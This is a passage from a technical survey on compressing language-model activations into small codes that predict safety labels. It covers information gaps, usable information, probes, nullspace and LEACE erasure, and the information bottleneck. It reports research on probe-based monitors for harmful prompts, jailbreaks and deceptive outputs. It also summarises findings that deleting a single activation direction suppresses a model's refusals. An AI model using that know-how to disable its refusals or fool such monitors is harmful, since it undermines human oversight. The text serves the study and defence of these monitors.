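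On those cases, the lowest average loss with full information was 0.1864. With the policy text and two features, it was 0.3030, a gap of 0.1166. A second autoencoder, trained with a different seed, gave a gap of 0.1082. Without the policy text, the gaps were 0.1484 and 0.1334. The policy text therefore supplied some of the information the features lacked, but most of the gap remained.

The gap depends heavily on what the loss measures. On the same cases, the gaps are 0.052 and 0.031 when the loss scores only safety, and 0.205 and 0.201 when it scores only policy adherence. The two features apparently omit much more information about what the policy allows than about what is dangerous, although this breakdown was done after the main analysis and has no confidence intervals.

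The Qwen results show all four risks. Here an automatic judge supplied the scores, and the controller did not see the policy text. The allowed family was linear rules, which set the probability of each strategy to a weighted sum of the on/off features plus a constant.

| Input | R_full | R_T | R_D | R_fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, layer 17 | 0.338 | 0.494 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| 16 features, layer 19 | 0.338 | 0.398 | 0.444 | 0.466 |

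With two features, the information gap is 0.156, about three quarters of the total excess, and better training could recover very little of that excess. With sixteen features, the information, accessibility and fitting gaps are 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022, so more than half of the excess comes from the rule and its training. Someone who saw only the fitted rule's loss of 0.466 might have blamed the features for the whole excess. When Li and Shen also allowed the rule to use pairs of features, the accessibility gap fell to 0.007, and with triples it disappeared. The two rows also differ in layer, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding features.

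### How far to trust a recorded table

The calculation is exact for the recorded scores, but those scores are noisy measurements of each strategy's true loss, so picking the lowest one tends to underestimate that loss. Suppose two strategies both have a true average loss of 1/2, and each score is independently 0 or 1 with equal chance. Taking the lower score in every case gives an apparent full-information risk of about 1/4. In a large cell, each strategy's scores average about 1/2, so the table shows a gap of about 1/4 when the true gap is zero. Scoring more responses per case corrects this error, but adding more cases doesn't.

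Li and Shen prove that if every entry in the table is within r of its true value, the information gap is within 2r of its true value, and they give a formula for r. With 96 cases and three strategies, guaranteeing at 95% confidence that a gap of 0.1166 is above zero takes about 1,400 responses per case and strategy, even if the judge is unbiased. The human ratings cover only one response per case and strategy. However, the guarantee is very conservative, and the human scores ranked the intended strategy best in 92.7% of the held-out cases, which suggests that noise did not create most of the gap. The agreement between the two autoencoders is weaker evidence than it seems, because both gaps come from the same scores and noise would raise both.

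The sizes of the measured losses and gaps also depend partly on the judge. The automatic and human losses for SmolLM2 had a rank correlation of only 0.379, and their average difference was 0.311 on a scale from 0 to 1. The automatic judge gave a lower average loss than the human raters where assisting was the right strategy (0.004 versus 0.288) and a higher one where refusing was right (0.519 versus 0.196). On the 96 held-out cases, both sets of scores produced positive gaps, but the automatic ones, 0.046 and 0.043, were less than half the size of the human-rated ones.

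A gap of zero can also be misleading when nearly every case has its own code. As the number of features rises from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32, the human-rated gap for the first autoencoder falls from 0.1166 to 0.0972, 0.0647, 0.0159 and zero. This does not show that 32 on/off features are sufficient, because they split the 96 cases into 91 cells, and none of the 91 codes occurred among the 144 fitting cases. With 64 features, every case has its own code, so the "best rule" is a lookup table of the right answers and offers no guidance for a new case. The same happens whenever all the inputs differ, as they do for raw activations and for the exact score of a probe.

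Chance fitting can reduce the measured gap even when cells hold several cases. In the first of the Phi experiments, a controller with the policy text and a constant code had a gap of 0.1377. Two real features reduced the gap to 0.0557, but shuffled codes also reduced it, to 0.0933, so more than half of the apparent improvement required no information about the cases. The policy text divided the 96 cases into groups of 12, and a code with four values splits each group into cells of about three, which are easy to fit by chance. Choosing each cell's strategy on one set of cases and scoring it on another removes this bias, although the result then includes some fitting error.

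For a continuous score, we can sort values into bins and apply the exact formula to the bins. Binning can itself lose information, so a positive gap for the bins doesn't prove a gap for the score. Li and Shen give a correction, but it requires knowing a limit on how fast the expected losses change within a bin. The other way to prevent memorisation is to restrict which rules can be applied to the representation.

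### Sufficiency for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this restriction into the definition of information. Let V be a family of readers, such as all logistic probes. The best log loss within the family is

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

where f[X](Y) is the probability that reader f gives to the true label after seeing X. The usable information is the improvement over the best reader that sees nothing, written ∅:

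I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The family V must include readers that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. In terms of the four risks, H_V(Y|T) is R_D under log loss, and H_V(Y|T) − H(Y|T) is the accessibility gap.

Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could learn as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but a realistic reader can learn almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, points out that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. A computed feature adds no information, but it can make existing information easier to use.

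The three-feature version of the eight-pattern example shows the same effect on a small scale. The best logistic reader of all three features has a log loss 0.0016 nats above the optimum, so it can use about 0.033 of the 0.035 nats available. Replacing the three features with one number, the true log-odds of an unsafe output, gives a strictly coarser representation with five cells instead of eight, but a logistic reader can use all 0.035 nats. With a limited reader, a coarser representation can therefore have a lower loss than a finer one, and the excess loss of T over A can be negative.

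*Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a representation adds to a baseline by training two probes. One reads the baseline together with the representation, and the other reads the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. If the baseline is the coarse representation T and the addition is the full representation A, the difference between the probes' losses is a usable-information version of I(A;Y|T), where Y is the safety-relevant property. This is a better test than training one probe on T and another on A and comparing their losses, because a probe that can ignore A can't do worse with both inputs than with T alone, apart from sampling and training error. If adding A lowers the loss by no more than ε, then T is ε-sufficient for that family of probes. A more powerful family might still find information about Y in A that T lacks.

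An average also may not show where the loss occurs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of usable information, which compares, for each case, the log probability that a reader assigns to the true label with and without the input. The value is negative when the reader assigns the true label a higher probability without the input. Averaging these values separately over a group such as disguised requests would show whether a summary that works well overall fails on that group.

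A further attraction of usable information is that we can estimate it with a guarantee. Estimators of ordinary mutual information work poorly in high dimensions, and one common estimator can't return more than the logarithm of its batch size. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error for usable information by a term for the complexity of V plus

2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N)

where N is the number of cases, B limits the size of the log probabilities, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For a safety label the guarantee is weak in practice. With 10,000 cases, predicted probabilities no lower than about 0.05 (B = 3) and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.16 nats, more than four times the information in the eight-pattern example. Repeated resampling of held-out cases will usually give a more useful error range, though without the same guarantee.

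*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) uses the same measure to define sufficiency for a given family V of readers. A representation is V-sufficient if no other representation has more usable information about the label. Equivalently, some reader in V can use it to reach the lowest loss that any representation would allow. This standard is stricter than matching the activations, because the activations may not be V-sufficient themselves. In the example, the log-odds are V-sufficient for logistic readers but the three features are not, so V-sufficiency doesn't rule out the single-number answer.

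Dubois and colleagues call a representation minimal when no reader in V can tell apart two cases with the same label. To measure this, they give the cases within each class arbitrary labels and check how well readers can predict them. Across 562 neural networks, the degree of minimality was highly correlated with how well the networks generalised. When V contains every reader, V-sufficiency and this minimality condition together are equivalent to ordinary minimal sufficiency. But these results assume that the input fully determines the label, which is often false for safety labels. When labels are uncertain, V-sufficiency is still a meaningful target, but the minimality condition can penalise information that the forecast needs. In the eight-pattern example, a pattern with a 0.10 chance of an unsafe output and one with a 0.42 chance both produce mostly safe outputs. A risk score has to distinguish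 the two patterns, but the minimality condition would penalise a representation that does.

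## Compressing with probes: fewer directions, simpler classifiers

Probes are the simplest limited readers, and compressing activations with them takes the least compute. The method is to fit the best available probe on the full activations, restrict it step by step, and keep the last version whose held-out loss stays within the tolerance. A one-number summary from a linear probe isn't evidence that the model stores the label along one direction, because a linear probe produces one number either way.

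### Fitting a probe and then restricting it

The first step is to run labelled prompts through the frozen model and record the activations. Each prompt gives one vector per layer and token, so we have to choose a layer and a way to combine tokens. *Learning to Stay Safe* uses only the last input token. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average over all T tokens of the prompt:

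z = (1/T) Σ_t h_t

Averaging activations across a long prompt can dilute a short harmful passage, while the last token's activation contains only what attention has carried forward to it. Either choice may lose information before the probe is fitted, and the probe's excess loss won't account for that lost information.

To choose a layer, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, use linear discriminant analysis, which gives one direction per layer:

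w ∝ S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations of unsafe and safe prompts, and S measures the spread within each class. They keep the layer with the highest AUROC, which is the chance that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one. They had only 100 validation prompts, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to identify the best layer. The imprecise choice did little harm, because the chosen layer was always within 0.015 of the best. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, both early and late layers reach about 0.9, but the best layer differs between models, so the method pools risk scores from several layers.

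The next step is to fit a logistic probe, ŷ = σ(w·h + b), by minimising

−(1/n) Σ_i [y_i log ŷ_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − ŷ_i)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the average log loss, and the second penalises large weights. Cross-validation sets λ. Without the penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 500 prompts, including a random one. Ermellino and colleagues, for example, train on 500 prompts per domain.

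We can then restrict the probe in several ways. Replacing ‖w‖² with the sum of the absolute weights sets many weights to exactly zero, which limits the number of coordinates. For a label with K classes, the weights form a matrix W with K rows, and we can limit its rank by writing

W = LR

where R has only r rows, so the probe reads just the r numbers in Rh. We can also limit the description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify the probe and then the labels, given its predictions.

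Dropping coordinates one at a time according to how well each predicts the label on its own can discard a coordinate that is useful in combination with others. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and a within-class correlation of 0.8. The first averages 1 higher in unsafe cases than in safe ones, and the second has the same average in both. Alone, the first has an AUROC of 0.76 and the second 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first raises the AUROC to 0.88, because it cancels noise they share.

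The tolerance should be set relative to the loss of the best probe of any kind on the full activations, because comparing linear probes only with each other can't show what linear probes miss. Choosing among many restricted probes also favours those that did well by chance, so the final excess loss should be measured on held-out cases that weren't used to make the choice.

Safety papers mostly report AUROC or F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which give little indication of whether a probe meets a tolerance in nats. *Learning to Stay Safe* reports an AUROC above 0.9 for harmful intent in all its model families. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 means that a threshold with equal error rates misclassifies 18% of each class. If 3.66% of answers are harmful, the rate Mishra and colleagues found, only about 15% of alarms at that threshold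 would be correct.

### Why a linear probe always finds one direction

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label computes w·h + b, so the only information it uses from the activation h is the single number w·h. Its rank is already one and can't be reduced further. When a paper reports that one direction separates safe from unsafe prompts, it has shown that a linear probe predicts well. That result is informative, but any linear probe for a yes-or-no label uses only one direction.

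One direction is exactly sufficient under a well-known condition. If the activations in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, with different means μ₁ and μ₀ but the same covariance Σ, then

log [P(Y=1 | h) / P(Y=0 | h)] = w·h + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Linear discriminant analysis estimates this direction. If the covariances differ, the log-odds also contain squares and products of coordinates, and one direction is generally not enough.

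Ermellino and colleagues tested eight small models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. On the largest, a logistic probe reached an F1 of 0.990 for finance, 0.80 to 0.83 for social media, 0.878 for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to override the system's own) and 0.749 for ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech. They fitted a separate direction for each domain and language, so the results support one direction per domain rather than a single direction for safety. They attribute the low ToxiGen score to the limits of a single direction, but they didn't try a nonlinear probe, so noisy labels or uninformative activations could explain it equally well. Their causal test doesn't show which explanation is right, because it subtracts a multiple of the probe's direction from an activation and scores the result with the same probe. Subtracting a large enough multiple will change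 the probe's classification whether or not the model uses that direction.

A single direction can also produce many cells. In the three-feature version of the eight-pattern example, we can give 4 points for instructions, 2 for a named victim and 1 for avoiding detection. Each pattern then gets a different score from 0 to 7, so the score is as fine as the full list. To make it coarser, we have to group its values. If we group the predicted chance into ten equal bins, the log loss rises by about 0.002 nats for forecasts around 0.26 and by about 0.01 nats for forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so rare harms need narrower bins.

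### What would show that more directions matter

Giving a logistic probe a second direction achieves nothing by itself, because a weighted sum of two directions is another direction:

a(u₁·h) + c(u₂·h) = (a u₁ + c u₂)·h

A second direction can help only if the classifier is nonlinear, or if something other than the label determined the first direction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) illustrates the second case. It reduces activations to their top k principal components (the directions along which they vary most) and then fits a logistic probe. Across four model sizes, the probe's AUROC is 0.61 to 0.80 with one component and more than 0.98 with twenty. The full linear probe, which also uses a single direction, reaches at least 0.999. These results show that the direction of greatest variance predicts deception poorly and that a good direction lies within the top few dozen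 components. The paper instead concludes that the deception signal is "genuinely multidimensional", but small neural networks did not meaningfully outperform the full linear probe, so there is almost no evidence for a second direction on this dataset.

A gain from a nonlinear probe is better evidence, but the probe may be either using more directions or fitting a better curve to the same score. In the eight-pattern example, the best logistic reader of the three features falls 0.0016 nats short of the optimum. The chance of an unsafe output never falls as the 4-2-1 score rises, so a step-shaped curve fitted to that score can reproduce all five values and close the gap without a second direction. It therefore makes sense to fit a flexible curve to the linear score first and count only further improvement as evidence for more directions.

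Oldfield and colleagues measured the total nonlinear gain for harmful prompts. Their probe extends the linear one with higher powers:

s = w₀ + w·z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr (u_kr·z)^k

k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Training started with the linear part and then added one power at a time, with the earlier terms frozen, so every shorter version is also a working probe. The data came from WildGuardMix, with 86,800 training and 1,700 test examples. The F1 scores below are averages over five seeds.

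| Model | Validation, linear | Validation, polynomial | Test, linear | Test, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

On the test set, the polynomial probe improves F1 over the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, it would need about a million extra weights to read up to 256 more directions. F1 falls by much more between validation and test, 9 to 13 points, and Qwen3 loses nearly all of its nonlinear gain. Someone willing to lose a point or two of F1 would keep the linear probe. These gains are averages, though, and for some models and categories of harm the polynomial raised accuracy by up to 10%.

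The extra terms seem to matter mainly for prompts where the prediction is uncertain. In a second experiment, Oldfield and colleagues computed the next power only when the current prediction fell between two confidence thresholds. With suitable thresholds, this often performed as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

### Removing the first direction

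Another way to look for further directions is to delete the first one and see whether the label is still predictable. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. It fits a linear classifier with unit direction w, removes that direction from every activation,

h′ = h − (w·h)w

and fits a new classifier to what remains. This repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

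The number of rounds can overstate the dimension of the label. If both classes in the two-coordinate example are normally distributed, the best direction, the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second, is exactly sufficient. Yet a new probe trained after removing this direction still reaches an AUROC of 0.63, because the difference between the class means doesn't lie along that direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that, for gender information in word vectors, a single projection removing the difference between the class means gave about as much protection against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of the iterative procedure.

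*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection is enough. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant, under any loss that is convex in the prediction, exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. Jensen's inequality shows that equal means are sufficient. It implies that a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at all of them, and always predicting that output does at least as well.

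The method named in the title makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no label, its formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·δ), with δ = m₁ − m₀ and w = Σ⁻¹δ

where μ is the mean of all activations and Σ is now their overall covariance. The formula measures each activation along the best linear direction w and subtracts the corresponding amount along δ, the difference between the means. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, this removes at most one direction (after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in all directions). Success in removing all linear information with one projection is therefore guaranteed for any yes-or-no label and can't show that the label is one-dimensional.

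A nonlinear probe's performance afterwards is more informative. If the classes were normal with equal covariance, the probe would recover nothing about the label. By contrast, suppose that two independent features are each on half the time, and that an output is unsafe when exactly one of them is on. The class means are already equal, so the method removes nothing and no linear probe beats a constant prediction, even though the two features together determine the label.

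The choice of score also matters here. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the classes have equal means. For example, if safe cases always score 0, and unsafe cases score −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise, both classes average 0, but reversing the sign of the score gives an AUROC of 0.9.

Even genuine information about the label that remains after erasing one direction doesn't prove that a sufficient representation needs more than one. The model may store the same information twice, so the label stays predictable after one copy is erased, even though the second copy adds nothing to the first. Conditional probing can test whether the remainder adds anything by checking whether a nonlinear probe predicts the label better from the original score and the remainder together than from the score alone.

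### The dimension of refusal and deception

Most studies of the dimension of refusal measure how many directions someone has to change to control the model, rather than how many numbers are needed to predict whether it will refuse. *Minionese* (2026) summarises this work. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that deleting one direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests and that adding it makes models refuse harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues then found multi-dimensional cones of directions that can all control refusal.

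In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) define the steering dimension as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. They find that one direction is enough for refusals that come from safety training, and that several different directions work about equally well. Even five directions did not reliably control refusals in general contexts. These results don't carry over directly to prediction, because several directions that control the same behaviour may contain overlapping information about it, and a direction that triggers refusal when added may predict natural refusals poorly.

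How the label is defined affects how well a single direction can predict it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that the directions differ. Those for safety and content-policy refusals are closer to each other than to those for refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. A probe for "any refusal" has to detect all 11 kinds with one weighted sum. Comparing its loss with that of a nonlinear classifier that uses all 11 scores would show how much worse the prediction is with a single number.

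Some measures of dimension don't use the label. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance, and finds that refusals of harmless requests need substantially more than refusals of harmful ones. But this variance includes differences in topic and wording, so a higher count may only mean that the harmless requests were more varied.

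Different methods can also give different directions for the same label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in one small model, the difference between the class means and the probe's direction have a cosine similarity of only 0.46. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones about 0.02. The formula w = Σ⁻¹δ leads us to expect such a difference when coordinates are correlated, and it doesn't imply that refusal has two dimensions.

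The number of directions needed may also depend on how the model was trained. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) gives evidence that refusal becomes nearly one-dimensional when the refusals in the training data mostly begin with similar words. If so, finding that one direction is enough for one model is weak evidence that one is enough for a model trained on more varied refusals.

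The evidence is thinner for deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites a finding by Natarajan and colleagues that different types of deception can have different representations, some of which overlap heavily. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) is well suited to the question because it compares a logistic probe with nonlinear probes and with a probe that reads two directions, one for truth and one for polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). The linear probes' near-perfect scores in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* come from one dataset, and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) warns that probes with such scores can transfer unevenly to new data.

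### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

A probe can output one number and still be very complicated. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer network on the last token's final-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B. They give its size as 12.6 million parameters, although the layer sizes they list imply about 13.9 million. The network reached an F1 of 99.1% on the undisguised prompts of WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0.

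They conclude that the safety information is "organized in linearly separable form", but they report no linear probe. Their network has about 3,000 times as many parameters as a logistic probe on the same 4,096 numbers, and its first two layers each output 2,048 numbers, so its good predictions are not evidence that the representation is minimal. The representation may not be sufficient either, since BeaverDam, a text classifier with 7 billion parameters, has a published result of 89.9% on BeaverTails.

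None of this matters much if the aim is to monitor a model with little compute. The network ran in under a millisecond, and Khatri and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers++, in which lightweight probes matched external classifiers with a fortieth of the compute. Oldfield and colleagues describe earlier work, including a 2025 post from the AI company Anthropic, in which a probe screens every input and passes only the uncertain ones to a larger model. But a claim about what the activations contain needs more evidence than a probe's accuracy, because a large enough probe may learn the task itself from regularities that have little to do with the label.

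Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising and memorising individual words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

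selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network scored 0.1 points higher on the real task, but it was also much more able to memorise. Limiting the linear probe to 10 directions for 45 parts of speech lowered its score by only 0.2 points. These figures are not evidence about current models, but they show how a rank limit can work when a label has many classes.

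The test must be adapted for safety labels, because they belong to whole prompts. If every prompt gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new prompts, and every probe will look selective. The random labels have to depend on something that prompts share, such as topic or template. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed, and earlier states succeed more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Average AUROC was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes detected more than position.

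Low selectivity is harder to interpret, because activations contain the identity of each word and a probe can use it to do well on random word labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe appeared to be the least selective because it scored 74.48% on a control task, but it was the most selective in the paper's other tests.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the probe's complexity in the score. They imagine a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the activations, and count the bits needed to transmit the labels. One version, the variational code, charges for the probe explicitly:

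L = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | h_i)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights, where α is a distribution over weights agreed in advance and β is the distribution after training. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels given the probe. In the other version, the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels, each with K possible values, take t₁ log₂ K bits. For each later block, the sender and receiver both train a probe on the labels sent so far. The block's length in bits is the sum of −log₂ p over its labels, where p is the probability this probe gives to the true label. If the label is easy to learn from a representation, the code is short because the probe predicts well after only a few blocks.

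A probe on the first ELMo layer above the word embeddings reached 97.5% accuracy on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% on random labels. The variational code lengths differed far more clearly, at 85 and 470 kilobits, and the online code lengths were similar, at 96 and 515 kilobits.

Description length also gives a way to choose between a small probe and a large one. A standard large-sample approximation assigns ½ log₂ n bits to each free parameter, or about 6.6 bits for 10,000 cases. In the eight-pattern example, sending 10,000 labels without using the activations takes about 8,300 bits. A logistic probe on the three features saves about 480 of those bits and takes about 27 to describe, so sending it shortens the total message. At the same rate, a probe with 4,097 parameters would take about 27,000 bits to describe, more than three times as many as the labels. Like the large-sample rule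 for excess loss, this approximation gives too high a figure for a heavily penalised probe. The online code avoids the problem because its length depends only on how well the probe predicts each new block.

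## Learning a small code: bottleneck training and clustering

Restricting a probe simplifies the classifier, but even a linear probe can output a different number for every prompt. The information bottleneck limits the representation itself. Tishby and colleagues proposed it in 1999 as a search for the code T that minimises

I(A;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the information that the code stores about the activations, and the second is the information it gives about the label. The constant β sets the trade-off between them. Storing one more nat about the activations is worthwhile only if it adds at least 1/β nats about the label, so a smaller β favours a coarser code. The code may be random, so the same activation can get different codes on different occasions.

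### The trade-off and its curve

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also give a constrained form of the problem, which is to minimise I(A;T) while keeping I(T;Y) at or above some level α. If α equals I(A;Y), its largest possible value, the solutions are the minimal sufficient representations. The excess log loss of T is I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), so setting α to I(A;Y) − ε gives the ε-sufficient code that stores the least information about the activations. Storing the least information is a different standard from being coarsest, because I(A;T) ranks any two codes, even if neither can be computed from the other.

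The best encoder satisfies

p(t|a) = p(t) · exp(−β KL[p(y|a) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(a)

Here KL measures how far the forecast from code t is from the forecast from activation a, and Z(a) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The activation enters this formula only through p(y|a), so two activations with the same chance of an unsafe output have the same probability of getting each code. As β grows, each activation is assigned to the code with the closest forecast, and in the limit the solution is the Bayes quotient.

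The eight-pattern example shows what happens on the way. If each pattern has to go to one fixed cell, the best codes are these:

| Cells | Chances grouped together | Nats stored | Excess log loss | Best when β is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0 | 0.0349 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.18 / 0.26, 0.34, 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.0084 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.10 / 0.18, 0.26 / 0.34, 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.0032 | 73 |
| 4 | 0.10 / 0.18 / 0.26 / 0.34, 0.42 | 1.33 | 0.0014 | 148 |
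| 5 | each on its own | 1.61 | 0 | 204 |

Random codes start to improve on the constant at a slightly lower β, about 15. These values are high because the activations carry little information about the label. Separating the cells at 0.34 and 0.42 takes 0.28 nats of storage and improves prediction by only 0.0014 nats.

The two-cell code is also the wrong one for the alarm from the second section, which should sound when the chance is above 0.30. The code groups a chance of 0.26 with chances of 0.34 and 0.42, so an alarm that uses it has an average loss of 1.58, compared with 1.50 for the two cells designed for that alarm. The bottleneck measures prediction by log loss, so at a given size it keeps the distinctions that matter for forecasting, even if the alarm needs different ones. The two-cell code can't be computed from the three-cell code, so a larger β doesn't always just split the existing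 cells.

Plotting I(T;Y) against I(A;T) for the best code at each β gives the bottleneck curve, whose slope at each point is 1/β. The curve flattens as the code grows, because the code captures the most informative distinctions first. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (Piran, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2020) works through a problem of similar size, with five inputs and a yes-or-no label. The number of distinct forecasts in the code stays fixed over a range of β and then jumps at a critical value, where the algorithm also takes far longer to converge. When activations and label are jointly normal, the number of dimensions jumps instead. In Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's example with four informative directions, the code gains one dimension at each of β = 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10.

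### Training a noisy code on frozen activations

Solving these equations requires the joint distribution of activations and labels, which nobody has for a real model. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer et al., 2016) replaces both mutual information terms with bounds that can be optimised by training a neural network on samples.

The encoder is a small network that reads an activation and outputs a mean μ_k and a spread σ_k for each of K numbers. Each number in the code is then

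t_k = μ_k(a) + σ_k(a) · ε_k

where ε_k is standard normal noise. Because the noise is drawn separately, gradients can pass through μ and σ.

The information about the label depends on p(y|t), which is unknown. A second network, the decoder, supplies an approximation q(y|t), and since a KL divergence is never negative,

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(Y|T)]

The information stored depends on p(t), the overall distribution of codes, which is also intractable. Replacing it with a fixed distribution r(t), usually a standard normal, gives a bound in the other direction:

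I(A;T) ≤ E[KL(p(t|A) ‖ r(t))]

Putting the two bounds into the objective, dividing by β and dropping H(Y), which training can't change, leaves the loss

L = (1/n) Σ_i { E[−log q(y_i|t_i)] + λ KL(p(t|a_i) ‖ r) }, with λ = 1/β

The first part is ordinary log loss. With independent normal noise, the KL term has the closed form

½ Σ_k (μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − ln σ_k²)

Papers differ in which term they multiply by the constant. Alemi and colleagues multiply the compression term by β, so their β is λ here, and a larger value compresses more.

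For a language model, the inputs are frozen activations, recorded as for a probe. For each batch, the encoder computes μ and σ and combines them with random noise to produce codes, from which the decoder predicts the labels. The gradient of L then updates the encoder and decoder. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses this method to detect hallucinations in models that process images and text, with the outputs of individual attention heads as input.

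For a trained code, the decoder's held-out log loss is an upper bound on H(Y|T), and the held-out KL term is an upper bound on the information the code stores. Both bounds are subject to sampling error.

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a code of 256 numbers. At λ = 0.001 the error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for a comparable network without a bottleneck. The error rate rose sharply when λ exceeded about 0.01, because the code could no longer hold enough information to distinguish the ten digits. The most accurate codes had an information bound of 10 to 100 bits, although identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. Choosing λ for the lowest error will therefore probably produce a code that holds more information than the label needs.

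The number of coordinates is a poor measure of a code's size, since 256 very noisy numbers can store less than one precise number. Testing whether extra width helps can still be useful. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), widening a bottleneck from 64 to 1,024 numbers did not reliably improve detection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The change was small for Llama and Mistral, and the wider version was worse for OLMo3. The sweep started at 64, so it did not test whether four numbers would have done as well.

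### When the activations determine the label

The curve can be traced by varying β only if it bends. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that it doesn't when the label is a fixed function of the input. A code can never give more information about the label than it stores, or more than H(Y), the entropy of the label:

I(T;Y) ≤ I(A;T) and I(T;Y) ≤ H(Y)

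If Y is a function of A, some code reaches one of these limits at every size. The curve rises with slope 1 until the code is a copy of the label, then stays flat. The best code is that copy for every β above 1 and a constant for every β below 1. At exactly 1, all points on the rising line are equally good. Training with many different values of β would therefore keep producing the same two codes.

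Many safety labels are nearly a function of the activation. This is true when a fixed rule labels each prompt as harmful or harmless and the activations capture what the prompt asks for. Whether the model will give a harmful answer is less certain when it samples its words at random. Even then, the training data usually contain each activation once, with one label, so the label is a function of the activation within the training set. Kolchinsky and colleagues also prove that the problem appears gradually. When the label is only slightly random, the solutions for different β lie close to the same corner of the curve.

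This helps if one wants an exactly sufficient code, because almost any β leads to it. Finding a useful coarser code is harder. The rising line always includes a trivial solution that copies the label with some probability and otherwise outputs 0. This solution is optimal by the bottleneck's standard, but it compresses by discarding information at random, so it doesn't show which activations belong together.

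Kolchinsky and colleagues propose maximising a different objective:

I(T;Y) − λ I(A;T)²

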